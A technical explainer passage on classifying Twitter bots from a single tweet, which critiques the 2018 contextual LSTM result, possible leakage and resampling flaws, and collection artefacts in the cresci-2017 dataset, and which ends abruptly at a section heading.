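# Detecting social bots from a single tweet

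## What one tweet contains and what it means to call an account a bot

A social bot is a social media account that software controls wholly or partly. Some bots post weather warnings or match scores, some push advertisements or inflate follower counts, and some join political arguments under an invented name. Researchers have tried to detect them automatically since the early 2010s. Most of that work concerns Twitter (renamed X in 2023), because for years Twitter let outsiders collect far more of its data than Facebook did.

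The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns from examples of bots and humans and then sorts new cases. An account-level classifier uses an account's profile, its history of posts or its connections to other accounts. A tweet-level classifier uses only one tweet, and its main advantage is speed. Lundberg, Nordqvist and Matosevic (2018), in *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets*, found that fetching one account's full history took about 15 seconds under Twitter's download limits, which allowed about 5,770 accounts a day. The stream of Swedish-language tweets alone contained about 60,000 different users a day. A tweet-level classifier avoids this delay, but how far its results should be trusted depends on what is being classified and how much data "one tweet" includes.

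### Three questions behind the word "bot"

The broad definition above is close to the one in *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024), which describes accounts "controlled in part by algorithms". Many researchers require more than automation. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 103 papers and found that some applied the term to any account run by an algorithm, some only to programs that imitate people, and some treated social bots as adversaries by definition. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022), a critique of research that relies on the account-scoring tool Botometer, requires a social bot to be automated, pass for a person and try to steer discussion. Two researchers can therefore agree on the facts about a weather account but disagree about whether it is a social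 bot.

Separating three questions removes much of the confusion: whether a program wrote the message, whether software runs the account, and whether the account deceives people about who or what is behind it. An automated tweet is one in which a program produced some or all of the wording, whoever owns the account. If software runs the account, the account is a social bot. Either can occur with or without deception.

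| Case | Did a program write the message? | Does software run the account? | Does the account deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fitness app posts its owner's walk | Yes | No, apart from such posts | No |
| A bot reposts a person's words | No | Yes | Only if it poses as a person |
| A person posts text from a language model | Yes | No | Not about who runs it |
| A weather bot carries a label | Yes | Yes | No |
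| A person and a program share an account | Sometimes | Partly | Depends on what the profile claims |
| A paid worker plays an invented citizen | No | No | Yes |

Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a fitness app tweet that begins "I was out walking 8.02 km". The tweet is automated because the app supplied that sentence. A tweet is not automated if a photo app merely forwards a caption that its user typed. By the same reasoning, a bot that reposts a human tweet adds no new automated text.

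The walker's account also shows a weakness in the definition of a social bot. Taken literally, "partly" would include anyone whose running app tweets for them. Nobody intends that, but how much automation makes an account a bot remains unsettled. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) ask whether a person who schedules tweets in advance is already a "cyborg", the usual word for a mixture of human and automated control. They ask the same about a broadcaster's account that tweets automatically under occasional supervision. They also describe people who volunteered their real profiles for automation during the 2017 British general election, where software did the posting but the names and political opinions were genuine. *Exploring social bots* (2024) still described the threshold as hard to establish.

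Language models have widened the gap between how a message is written and how the account behind it is run. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-powered social bots as users who post AI-generated content. That is a workable shorthand for catching fake personas, but it also covers a person who asks a chatbot to polish every post, even though no program controls that person's account.

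Open automation is ordinary. X permits scheduled news and weather posts, requires automated accounts to carry a label and name their operator, and forbids them to impersonate humans. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,389 Reddit accounts that users had identified as bots and rated by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". Many of them moderated forums or answered commands. The sample leans towards benign bots, since covert ones may delete their accounts before receiving the ten votes the study required.

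An account can also deceive people without being automated. Gorwa and Guilbeault reserve the word "sockpuppet" for fake identities that people operate by hand, and complain that press coverage of "Russian bots" lumped sockpuppets together with bots. Deception and harm are also distinct. Stieglitz and colleagues treat imitation of humans and malicious intent as independent dimensions, because some spam bots do not imitate humans, while some joke-writing bots produce very human text but say in their profiles that they are bots.

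### Three meanings of "a single tweet"

On a screen, a tweet is a sentence or two beside a name and a picture, but a program downloads it as a structured record. X's *Tweet object* documents the older version of that record field by field. Researchers who report results "from a single tweet" may mean the text alone, the text with message metadata (data about the tweet itself), or the full record, which adds profile metadata (data about the account). An invented example shows how much this choice matters.

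| Part of the record | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Text | "Morning ferry to the islands cancelled again. Third time this month! #harbour", followed by a link |
| Message metadata | Time 06:00:00; posting software "FerryFeed"; one hashtag, one link, no mentions; not a reply; no retweets or likes |
| Profile metadata | Account 400 days old; 28,800 tweets; 310 followers; follows nobody; has liked nothing; description "Automated ferry notices from the harbour office" |

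The text alone doesn't show whether the tweet came from an irritated commuter or from a template with a counter in it. Occasionally the wording does indicate that a machine wrote the text. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) counts 1,205 tweets, all from one network of Twitter accounts, containing phrases such as "as an AI language model". Even such a phrase is evidence only about who wrote the words, since a careless human could have pasted them into the tweet.

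The message metadata affect how likely it is that the account is a bot. The name "FerryFeed" suggests a dedicated posting program, although a person may have typed the notice into it. The lack of likes and retweets is weaker evidence than it seems, because these counts are recorded when the tweet is collected, and a tweet collected seconds after posting has had no time to receive any.

The profile leaves little doubt that the account is automated. It has posted 28,800 tweets in 400 days, an average of 72 a day, or one every 20 minutes around the clock. It has never liked anything, and it describes itself as automated. If the description instead read "Nurse, mother of two, island born", the numbers would be the same, but the account would be impersonating a person rather than openly providing a public service.

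The full record is a single observation only in a technical sense, because its running total of 28,800 tweets summarises 400 days of behaviour. Studies that work "from one tweet" can therefore be solving problems of very different difficulty. Trokhymovych and colleagues judge the text alone. Kudugunta and Ferrara (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection*, add six counts, such as links and retweets. Lundberg, Nordqvist and Laitinen, in *Towards a language independent Twitter bot detector*, ignore the wording and use ten properties of the message and the profile.

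X also supplies less data with a tweet than it used to. The older record included the author's profile, but X's *Data Dictionary* lists only the identifier, the text and the edit history as default fields, and a program has to request the rest. X removed the field naming the posting software on 20 December 2022, according to its *Changelog*, so anyone collecting the ferry tweet today would not see "FerryFeed".

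### What takes more than one tweet to see

Hundreds of posts spaced exactly 20 minutes apart, day and night, are not a coincidence or a person using a scheduler, though a single post at exactly six o'clock could be explained by either. Profile metadata cannot replace the timestamps of individual posts, because an account that averages 72 tweets a day may post every 20 minutes or post all 72 within an hour. For this reason Lundberg, Nordqvist and Matosevic left periodic posting to a separate classifier, which they used only on accounts whose history they had already downloaded. Detecting repetition also takes at least two messages, since an advertisement can look like a personal recommendation until near-copies of it turn up.

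Coordination takes several accounts, and according to Yang and colleagues, coordinated accounts often look normal when examined individually, and not all of them are automated. In *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram channels during a crisis, a search for identical text caught every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than chance when each channel posted its own paraphrase. Comparing the meaning of posts instead caught every campaign in which each channel published four posts a day on the planted theme.

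More posts do not guarantee a right answer, though. According to *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), a single post may contain too little signal to attribute. But any one indicator of coordination can mislead even across many posts, because a channel with a narrow subject repeats itself even without coordination.

### Labels that tweets inherit from their accounts

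A classifier learns from labelled examples, and most datasets label accounts rather than individual tweets. Researchers decide that an account is a bot and then count everything it posted as bot tweets. Kudugunta and Ferrara present this as an advantage. Their labels for 8,386 accounts gave them 11,834,866 labelled tweets, or about 1,400 per account. The dataset *TwiBot-22* (2022) uses much less human judgement per tweet. Experts examined 1,000 of its million users, automatic methods labelled the rest, and some 88 million tweets took the labels of the accounts that posted them.

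Because each tweet inherits its account's label, a tweet-level classifier learns to estimate whether a tweet comes from an account that somebody labelled a bot, rather than whether a program wrote it. If a spam account copies a stranger's remark about the rain, the dataset labels the remark a bot tweet, and a classifier that calls it human is scored as wrong, even though a human wrote it. The fitness app's automated sentence about the walk counts as human because it appears in a human account. Kudugunta and Ferrara themselves note that bot accounts can mix generated tweets with human-written ones.

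If tweets from the same account appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score misleadingly well by recognising links and phrases the account often uses. Trokhymovych and colleagues avoid this by putting all of a user's tweets in one set or the other.

Labelling tweets one at a time is possible but laborious. Lundberg, Nordqvist and Matosevic used 10,000 tweets labelled by hand. In the later study with Laitinen, each annotator also received a link to the tweet on Twitter and could see the user's other posts there, so even when labelling a single tweet, annotators had access to more than its contents.

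### How to read the scores

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tweets, 100 are from bots and 900 are from humans. A classifier correctly flags 80 of the bot tweets and wrongly flags 45 of the human tweets.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of bot items before any classifier runs | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Recall | Share of bot items that the classifier flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
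| False positive rate | Share of human items that it wrongly flags | 45 of 900, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that really are bots | 80 of 125, or 64% |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more often a signal (here, a flag) occurs among bots than among humans | 80% ÷ 5% = 16 |

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. This classifier wrongly flags only one human tweet in 20, yet more than a third of its flags are mistakes, because human tweets far outnumber bot tweets. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this high share of mistaken flags. Accuracy is 93.5% here, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

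Most classifiers produce a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which an item is flagged as a bot. Moving the cut-off changes every figure in the table except the base rate. For a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off, researchers report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bot item scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Suppose two bot tweets score 0.9 and 0.4, and two human tweets score 0.6 and 0.1. The bot tweet scores higher in three of the four possible bot-human pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a classifier that scores every bot item above every human one has an AUC of 1.

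AUC measures only ranking, so a high AUC does not mean that a tweet with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of coming from a bot. Yang and colleagues, who include developers of Botometer, report that users commonly mistook its early scores for probabilities. Each score was the fraction of the program's decision trees that classified the account as a bot. Later versions show a number from zero to five instead.

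## The 2018 experiment that classified accounts from one tweet

The claim that one tweet can identify a bot with 96% accuracy comes from *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection*, which Kudugunta and Ferrara released in February 2018. Most classifiers at the time needed a few hundred tweets from an account, but Kudugunta and Ferrara trained a neural network to classify an account from one. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the weights in those calculations until the results fit labelled examples. Their network is tiny compared with today's language models, and the bots in its training data predate those models.

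### The tweets behind the result

The accounts came from cresci-2017, a widely used collection that other researchers had assembled in separate batches. *Twitter Bot Detection Using Bidirectional Long Short-term Memory Neural Networks* (Wei and Nguyen, 2020) describes one batch as bots that retweeted an Italian political candidate and another as bots that spammed products sold on Amazon.

| Group | Accounts | Tweets | Tweets per account |
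|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3,474 | 8,377,522 | 2,411 |
| Political retweeters | 991 | 1,610,176 | 1,625 |
| "Social spambots #2" | 3,457 | 428,542 | 124 |
| Amazon advertisers | 464 | 1,418,626 | 3,057 |

The dataset contains 3,457,344 bot tweets from 4,912 accounts. Humans wrote 71% of all the tweets, so a program that always answered "human" would classify that share of tweets correctly. But 59% of the accounts are bots.

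The political retweeters and the Amazon advertisers wrote 88% of the bot tweets, although spambots #2 has more than twice as many accounts as those two groups together. A tweet-level score on this mixture therefore depends mainly on two campaigns. The large number of labelled tweets also helps less than it seems to, because a classifier learns much less from a thousand similar adverts than from a thousand unrelated tweets.

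### From a tweet to a verdict

An invented tweet reads "Ferry CANCELLED again, third time in 9 days. Thanks @HarbourOffice #harbour" and ends with a link. It has four retweets, one reply and two likes when someone collects it.

The first step standardises the text. Software replaces every link, hashtag, number, user name and common emoji with a general tag, and puts everything into lower case. It also adds a tag after any word in capitals or with a drawn-out letter, such as "sooo". Without punctuation, the ferry tweet becomes thirteen tokens, or units of text (tags in italics): ferry, cancelled, *capitals*, again, third, time, in, *number*, days, thanks, *user*, *hashtag*, *link*. The network's input therefore shows that the tweet contained a link, but not where the link led.

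Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word. The vectors come from GloVe (Global Vectors), a method that derives them from how often words occur near one another. According to Wei and Nguyen, the Twitter version drew on 2 billion tweets and covers 1.2 million words. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors also reflect meaning, so "cat" minus "kitten" is close to "dog" minus "puppy". Kudugunta and Ferrara tried vectors of 25, 50, 100 and 200 numbers. With 50, the ferry tweet becomes a sequence of thirteen 50-number vectors.

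Averaging those lists would lose the order of the words. The vectors instead pass one at a time through a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997 that carries a running memory from each word to the next. Three "gates", each a number between 0 and 1, control every value in the memory. The forget gate sets how much of the old value survives, the input gate how much new content enters, and the output gate how much of the result moves on:

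new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

output = output gate × tanh(new memory)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose that when the LSTM reaches "cancelled", one memory value is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the other two gates are 0.5, and the new content is −0.4. The memory value becomes 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the output is 0.5 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.24. The gates and the new content depend on the current word and the previous output, so "cancelled" can have one effect after "ferry" and another after "debt". Training sets the weights used to compute the gates and the new content.

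Kudugunta and Ferrara's LSTM produces 32 such outputs, and their values after the last token represent the whole tweet. The memory resets after each tweet, so the network learns nothing about the order in which an account posts its tweets.

The network then appends six counts from the tweet's metadata to the 32 numbers: retweets, replies, likes, hashtags, links and mentions. For the ferry tweet these are 4, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The 38 numbers go through a layer of 128 units and then a layer of 64. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A final calculation turns the last 64 numbers into a classification. Kudugunta and Ferrara call this design a contextual LSTM.

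During training, the network also makes an auxiliary prediction of the same label from only the 32 text numbers, before it receives the counts. Each prediction has a loss, which is a penalty for error, and the total loss is 0.2 times the auxiliary loss plus 0.8 times the main one. If the ferry tweet gave an auxiliary loss of 0.9 and a main loss of 0.4, the total would be 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. Kudugunta and Ferrara added the auxiliary prediction to guard against overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Because this prediction doesn't use the counts, it helps train the LSTM to extract useful information from the words alone.

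### What the words and the counts contributed

For comparison, Kudugunta and Ferrara gave four standard classifiers the six counts but no text. They then repeated this with a different mix of examples. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) enlarges the smaller class, here the bot tweets, by creating artificial examples that lie between real ones. For example, if one bot tweet has no retweets and two hashtags and another has four retweets and no hashtags, SMOTE might create a tweet with two retweets and one hashtag.

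The researchers followed SMOTE with one of two cleaning methods. Edited nearest neighbours (ENN) deletes an example if its label differs from those of the examples most similar to it. The Tomek links method deletes far fewer examples because it acts only where two examples with opposite labels are each other's closest neighbour.

| Information used | Best classifier | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
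| None | Always "human" | 70.8% | 0.5 |
| Six counts | Random forest | 80.4% | 0.777 |
| Six counts, SMOTE and Tomek links | Random forest | 77.5% | 0.775 |
| Six counts, SMOTE and ENN | AdaBoost | 92.3% | 0.907 |
| Text | LSTM, 50-number vectors | 95.5% | 0.957 |
| Text and six counts | Contextual LSTM, 50-number vectors | 96.2% | 0.963 |
| Text and six counts | Contextual LSTM, 200-number vectors | 96.3% | 0.964 |

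(A random forest lets many decision trees vote. AdaBoost combines many weak rules, each concentrating on the cases that earlier ones got wrong.)

Without resampling, using the counts improves on always answering "human" by less than ten percentage points. *Understanding Transformers for Bot Detection in Twitter* (2021), which uses a different set of accounts, reports averages of 0.83 links and 0.47 hashtags per bot tweet, against 0.58 and 0.29 per human tweet. These differences are clear across thousands of tweets but are of little use for classifying one tweet with a single link, which helps explain the small improvement.

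Nearly all of the network's accuracy came from the tweet's text. Adding the counts cut the error rate from 4.5% to 3.8% with 50-number vectors, a reduction of about 15%. Kudugunta and Ferrara put the reduction at nearly 20%, but that figure fits a comparison between the text-only network and the version with 200-number vectors, so part of the reduction comes from the longer vectors rather than the counts.

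It is harder to establish what the LSTM learned from the words. Kudugunta and Ferrara plotted its 32 outputs and found that most had clearly different distributions for human and bot tweets. One output was spread widely around a centre of about −0.6 for bot tweets but stayed in a narrow band around zero for human tweets. They take this as a sign that the LSTM learned complex features of language, but the plots would look much the same if it had learned to tell adverts and Italian politics from everyday chat.

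### The account-level results

In the same paper, Kudugunta and Ferrara got a better score with a much simpler program that classified accounts from ten profile fields and no text. The fields included the numbers of tweets, followers and likes given, and whether the account was verified. A random forest reached 98.4% accuracy and an AUC of 0.985. With data resampled by SMOTE and ENN, AdaBoost reached an AUC of 0.998.

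Twitter attached those profile fields to every tweet it supplied, so this classifier, too, could have run on the record of one tweet. On these data, ten facts about the author were more useful than the LSTM's analysis of the tweet's text. The comparison is loose because one score is calculated over accounts and the other over tweets, which gives the busiest accounts the most weight. According to the abstract, the account-level result came from "the same architecture", but the classifiers in the results are four standard ones and a plain two-layer network, none of which has an LSTM, so the result is not a success for the new design.

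### Counts that grow after posting

Three of the six counts (retweets, replies and likes) start at zero and grow after posting, which matters because the method's appeal is speed. A live classifier would get zeros for nearly every tweet, whoever wrote it, whereas the network was trained on an archive of older tweets. The text-only version, which uses none of the counts, scored less than one percentage point lower. A network trained with the counts could lose more on new tweets, since it may have learned to treat zero likes as a sign of a bot. Kudugunta and Ferrara did not test theirs on new tweets.

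### Whether the test tweets came from familiar accounts

Kudugunta and Ferrara do not say how they divided their tweets into training and test data, or whether tweets from one account could be in both. If they shuffled all the tweets and set aside a fifth for testing, an average Amazon advertiser would have about 2,450 tweets in the training data and 610 in the test data. Wei and Nguyen found that these accounts favour stock phrases such as "Check awesome" and "Read Fascinating", which a network could recognise without learning anything about unfamiliar bots. This fault is called leakage, which means that information about the test cases reaches the classifier during training.

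Research on hate speech suggests how much leakage can inflate a classifier's scores. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two LSTM-based classifiers of tweets that had scored above 93% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the dataset. Correcting other mistakes, without separating users, lowered the scores to 73% and 80%. Keeping each user's tweets entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data lowered them further, to 44% and 35%.

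A collapse on that scale is unlikely here, even if tweets from the same account appeared in both the training and test data. The bot tweets come from thousands of accounts instead of a handful, and replacing links and user names with tags removes some of the easiest things to memorise. The 96% may be only slightly too high, or not too high at all, but the published description is not detailed enough to tell. One sentence on how the accounts were divided would have settled this. *Towards Automatic Bot Detection in Twitter for Health-related Tasks* (2019), a study of account-level detection, reports that its training data came from 6,610 users and its test data from 1,652 others.

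Even if the data were strictly divided by account, the training and test sets could contain bots from the same campaign. If half of the Amazon advertisers were in each set, the network would be tested on new accounts from a campaign it was trained on. Batches of bots can differ so much that, in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), at most four yes-or-no questions were usually enough to tell which of seven datasets a spam account came from. A harder test would be to train the network on two of the bot groups and test it on the third, but Kudugunta and Ferrara report results only for the groups mixed together.

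Two later benchmark studies reran versions of their method on cresci-2017 and split the users at random, so no account appeared in both the training and test data. *TwiBot-20* (2021) reports an accuracy of 98.0%, and *TwiBot-22* reports 88.3%. The gap probably reflects different reconstructions of the method, because *TwiBot-20* describes a network that uses both text and metadata, while *TwiBot-22* classes the method as based on features alone. Both studies classified whole accounts, so their results don't show how well the network classifies a single tweet from an account that wasn't in its training data.

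### Whether resampling reached the test data

Oversampling raises the same concern because SMOTE builds artificial examples from real ones. If it runs before the data is split into training and test sets, some artificial training examples will be near-copies of test cases, and some artificial examples will end up in the test set. Splitting the data first and then resampling only the training set avoids both problems.

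Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 points of five random numbers each and labelled a tenth of them positive at random, so there was no pattern to learn. A classifier had an AUC of 0.49 without SMOTE, 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the division, and 0.95 with SMOTE applied before it. They also reran eleven published studies that predicted premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus, and could approach the published scores only by oversampling before the division.

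Kudugunta and Ferrara do not say whether they resampled their data before or after setting aside the test data. For eight of the nine classifiers they trained after SMOTE and Tomek links, accuracy and AUC agree to within 0.0004. An AUC calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, instead of from scores, is the average of the share of bots flagged and the share of humans cleared. That average equals accuracy when the test data contain as many bots as humans. Without resampling, the test data would have been 71% human for tweets and 59% bot for accounts. The most likely explanation is that the test data had also been resampled, although the figures cannot prove it.

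If the data was resampled before it was divided into training and test sets, the cleaning step is more suspect than the artificial examples. Classification from the counts was no better with Tomek links than without any resampling, but with ENN the best AUC rose to 0.907. Kudugunta and Ferrara suggest that ENN helps because bot tweets have nearly identical metadata. But ENN deletes examples that look like the opposite class, which are the hard cases, so using it before the division would have made the test easier. The account-level AUC of 0.998 also depends on SMOTE and ENN, so the 0.985 obtained without them is the safer figure.

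None of this directly affects the main result, because Kudugunta and Ferrara did not oversample the metadata for the contextual LSTM. But it may change what the AUC of 0.964 means. That figure is only 0.001 above the accuracy, which would be odd for an AUC based on scores but normal for one based on bot-or-human verdicts. If it comes from verdicts, and if the test data had the same mix of bot and human tweets as the whole dataset, the network flagged about 97% of bot tweets and wrongly flagged about 4% of human ones.

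### Two later networks that used only text

Wei and Nguyen's network resembles the text half of the 2018 design but is larger. It has three bidirectional layers of 200 units each, in which one LSTM processes the words from left to right and another from right to left. The network's representation of each word therefore reflects the words on both sides. It uses no counts or profile fields. Accuracy was 96.1% on a test set of human accounts and political retweeters, and 92.9% on one of human accounts and Amazon advertisers.

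Those figures probably describe a different task from the 2018 experiment, that of classifying accounts from many tweets each. Wei and Nguyen write that their approach detects spam tweets and not spam accounts, and the network takes in the words of a tweet. Yet they define accuracy as the share of users classified correctly, and their test sets contain equal numbers of human and bot accounts. The reported precision also suggests that they scored accounts. On the retweeter test, the network caught 97.6% of bots and wrongly flagged 6.5% of humans. With equal numbers of each, that gives a precision of 93.8%, close to the reported 94.0%. Counted by tweets, it would have been about 91%. Wei and Nguyen do not explain how they combined an account's tweets into one verdict.

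The paper's training data are just as unclear. The dataset it describes has 1,455 bots, and the two test sets use all of them (991 retweeters and 464 advertisers). The network may have been trained on one campaign and tested on the other, which would make the result impressive, or it may have been trained on tweets from the same accounts it was tested on. The paper cites a comparison in which human annotators spotted only 8% of the political retweeters, while the network found nearly all of them, but how much credit the network deserves depends on whether it had already been trained on that campaign's tweets.

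Mohammad, Khan and colleagues come closer to the original question in *Bot detection using a single post on social media* (2019), because they did classify single tweets. They used a convolutional network that detects informative sequences of three, four or five words. It distinguished human tweets from those of the political retweeters with 98.7% accuracy, and from those of spambots #2 with 93.0%. They attribute the difference to style, since the retweeters posted mostly broken sentences while spambots #2 wrote more like people. They report splitting the data 70/30 but, like Kudugunta and Ferrara, do not say whether they kept all of an account's tweets on the same side of the split.

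The 93.0% is also weaker than it sounds. The paper's data has almost twenty human tweets for every tweet from spambots #2, and the paper doesn't mention balancing them. If the experiment used the tweets in those proportions, a program that always answered "human" would have scored 95.1%.

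## The dataset behind the 2018 result and how classifiers fare on other data

Kudugunta and Ferrara, Wei and Nguyen, and Mohammad and colleagues all trained and tested their networks on tweets from cresci-2017. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues built the dataset to document a new kind of spambot that was hard for Twitter, ordinary users and existing software to recognise. Their paper, *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), describes three groups of these bots, and the 2018 network learned what a bot tweet looks like from those three groups alone.

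### Where the bots and the humans came from

A candidate for mayor of Rome hired a marketing firm that promoted him through the political retweeters, almost 1,000 automated accounts with stolen photographs and invented biographies. Each account usually posted a few quotations, songs or YouTube videos a day, but whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted him within minutes. The accounts in "social spambots #2" spent months promoting Talnts, a phone app for hiring artists. Most of their tweets were harmless, but they occasionally urged a particular user to buy the app's VIP version. The Amazon advertisers also mixed their product links with harmless posts.

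To find the bots, Cresci and colleagues gathered the accounts that had retweeted the candidate, used the hashtag #TALNTS or posted suspicious Amazon links. They then checked each account against all the others for shared behaviour, a sensible way to expose bots that look normal individually. They certified 94.5% of the hashtag's users and 89.3% of the Amazon linkers as bots, but only half of the candidate's retweeters.

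The dataset leaves out the other half, about 990 accounts, which presumably included real supporters. If it had included them as humans, a classifier would have had to distinguish automated praise for the candidate from genuine praise. Without them, a tweet in the dataset that praises the candidate almost certainly comes from a bot.

The human accounts came from an unrelated project that collected eyewitness reports of earthquakes. *Hybrid Crowdsensing* (Avvenuti, Bellomo and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, which collected new tweets whenever the US Geological Survey announced an earthquake anywhere in the world between February and May 2015. One experiment used tweets posted within about 15 kilometres of the epicentre, and another used tweets containing words such as "earthquake" or "quake". A classifier discarded tweets that seemed unrelated to the earthquake, and the system replied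 to the rest, for example by asking whether the writer had felt the shaking. It contacted about 16,000 people, and more than 3,600 answered. Cresci and colleagues write that they put a simple question to randomly chosen Twitter users, checked the replies by hand and kept the 3,474 accounts that answered, but the system had chosen these users because their tweets seemed related to an earthquake.

Every human in cresci-2017 had therefore posted at least one tweet that software judged to be about an earthquake, and had then replied to a stranger's question, so the dataset excludes people who ignore strangers.

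### One question that separates the two classes

In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify using a series of yes-or-no questions, and kept each series as short as possible. On cresci-2017, a tree with a single question, whether an account had ever used the word "earthquake", distinguished humans from bots with 98% accuracy.

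That figure is for the whole dataset, which also contains older spambots and purchased fake followers. Bots make up 76% of its accounts, so always answering "bot" would be 76% accurate. Hays and colleagues also report a balanced accuracy of 97%. This is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so the larger number of bots doesn't inflate it. They learned the reason for the rule after finding it, when they looked up several of the human accounts and saw that an automated account had replied to those users' earthquake tweets. The dataset's creators later confirmed where the accounts came from.

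Other datasets have similar giveaways. In *TwiBot-20*, checking whether Twitter had verified an account classifies accounts with 82% accuracy, within five percentage points of the best published result. Its creators started their search from well-known verified users and automatically labelled every verified account as human.

Hays and colleagues compare their 98% with the "essentially perfect" performance of a network that uses text, citing Kudugunta and Ferrara. This mixes up two results, because the near-perfect scores in that 2018 paper came from the account-level classifiers, which used no text.

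The earthquake rule cannot by itself explain the network's 96% on single tweets, because the rule uses all of an account's tweets. The humans in cresci-2017 wrote 2,411 tweets each on average. If a typical account mentioned an earthquake in five of them, the word would appear in about 0.2% of human tweets and could not help classify the rest.

The rule establishes that the two classes were collected in different ways, so a classifier could tell them apart by traces of the collection method instead of signs of automation. Language may be one such trace. Hays and colleagues note that the political retweeters posted many tweets in Italian, whereas the keywords Avvenuti and colleagues give as examples are English. If few of the humans wrote in Italian, a network could learn to treat Italian as a sign of a bot, which would work well on cresci-2017 but very badly on tweets from Italy. It could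 also learn to rely on a campaign's subject or stock phrases.

Kudugunta and Ferrara replaced hashtags, links and user names with general tags, so the network's input did not include #TALNTS, an Amazon address or the candidate's user name. It still contained all the other words, including the Italian ones and the product descriptions. It is unknown how much of the 96% depends on such shortcuts. A test on human tweets that matched the bots' language and subjects would give a good estimate.

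### Testing on datasets left out of training

A classifier that has learned something general about bots should also recognise bots that other researchers collected. To test this, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on nine datasets and tested them on a tenth, repeating the process so that each of the ten was left out once. The inputs appear to have been a few counts from each profile, such as followers and tweets. In the table, guessing would score 50%.

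| Dataset left out | Balanced accuracy on the training datasets' own test accounts | Balanced accuracy on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | 71% | 57% |
| yang-2013 | 83% | 62% |
| cresci-2015 | 78% | 83% |
| cresci-2017 | 75% | 84% |
| gilani-2017 | 78% | 52% |
| midterm-2018 | 77% | 77% |
| stock-2018 | 75% | 56% |
| feedback-2019 | 77% | 56% |
| rtbust-2019 | 76% | 53% |
| TwiBot-20 | 78% | 55% |

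The forests did little better than guessing on seven of the ten datasets. Cresci-2017 was an exception. The forest did better on it than on the datasets it was trained on, but about 40% of the bots in cresci-2017 were also in the training data. That training data included cresci-2015, which contains the same 3,351 purchased fake followers as cresci-2017, and yang-2013, which contains the same 1,000 spammers. Hays and colleagues attribute such exceptions to shared accounts or to research groups that reused their own methods.

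Even the human accounts differ from one dataset to another. A decision tree of at most three questions could identify which of six datasets a human account came from with a balanced accuracy of 43%, compared with 17% for guessing. More data of the same kind may therefore not help much, because each new dataset is collected in its own way.

### Withholding a whole botnet

In *LOBO* ("Leave One Botnet Out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) asked the narrower question of whether a classifier can recognise a botnet (a group of bots under one operator) when trained without any of its members. They collected more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 groups, and over a million accounts presumed to be human. They described each account with 30 features drawn from its profile and up to 3,200 of its tweets.

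To stop the largest groups from dominating, they took 500 accounts from each group that was big enough and an equal number of humans. With every group represented in the training data, the classifier was about 94% accurate. They then removed one group at a time from the training data and measured how many of its members the classifier still flagged. Average recall was 57.5% over 13 groups, with 100 repetitions for each.

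Two of the three groups behind the 2018 result were among the 13. When Echeverría and colleagues withheld the political retweeters, the classifier caught 49% of them. When they withheld the Talnts promoters, it caught 0.7%. (The paper's text swaps the descriptions of these two groups, but the numbers of accounts show which is which.) When they withheld a group of bots that posted job offers, it caught 2%.

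Adding just eight Talnts promoters to the training data let the classifier catch 72% of the others, and with 32 it caught 95%. This helps a platform that has confirmed a few members of a botnet and wants to find the rest. It also explains why ordinary tests overstate performance. A random split of cresci-2017 puts thousands of Talnts promoters in the training data, when a few dozen are enough for the classifier to recognize the group.

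Echeverría and colleagues call a similar average of 55%, from another version of their test, "almost as bad as random". That is too harsh, because the test measured only recall. Random guessing would also flag about half of all humans. Their best classifier, when trained on every group, wrongly flagged about 1% of them. A classifier that misses nearly half of an unfamiliar botnet but rarely flags a human is still useful.

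In another respect, the 57.5% average recall is too high, because two of the 13 groups overlap. One consists of 721 fake followers bought from three sellers, and the other consists of the 624 of them that came from one seller. When the researchers withheld either group, many of its accounts stayed in the training data as part of the other. Recall was 87% and 89% on these two groups, and without them the average falls to 52%.

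### Benchmarks that draw humans and bots from one crawl

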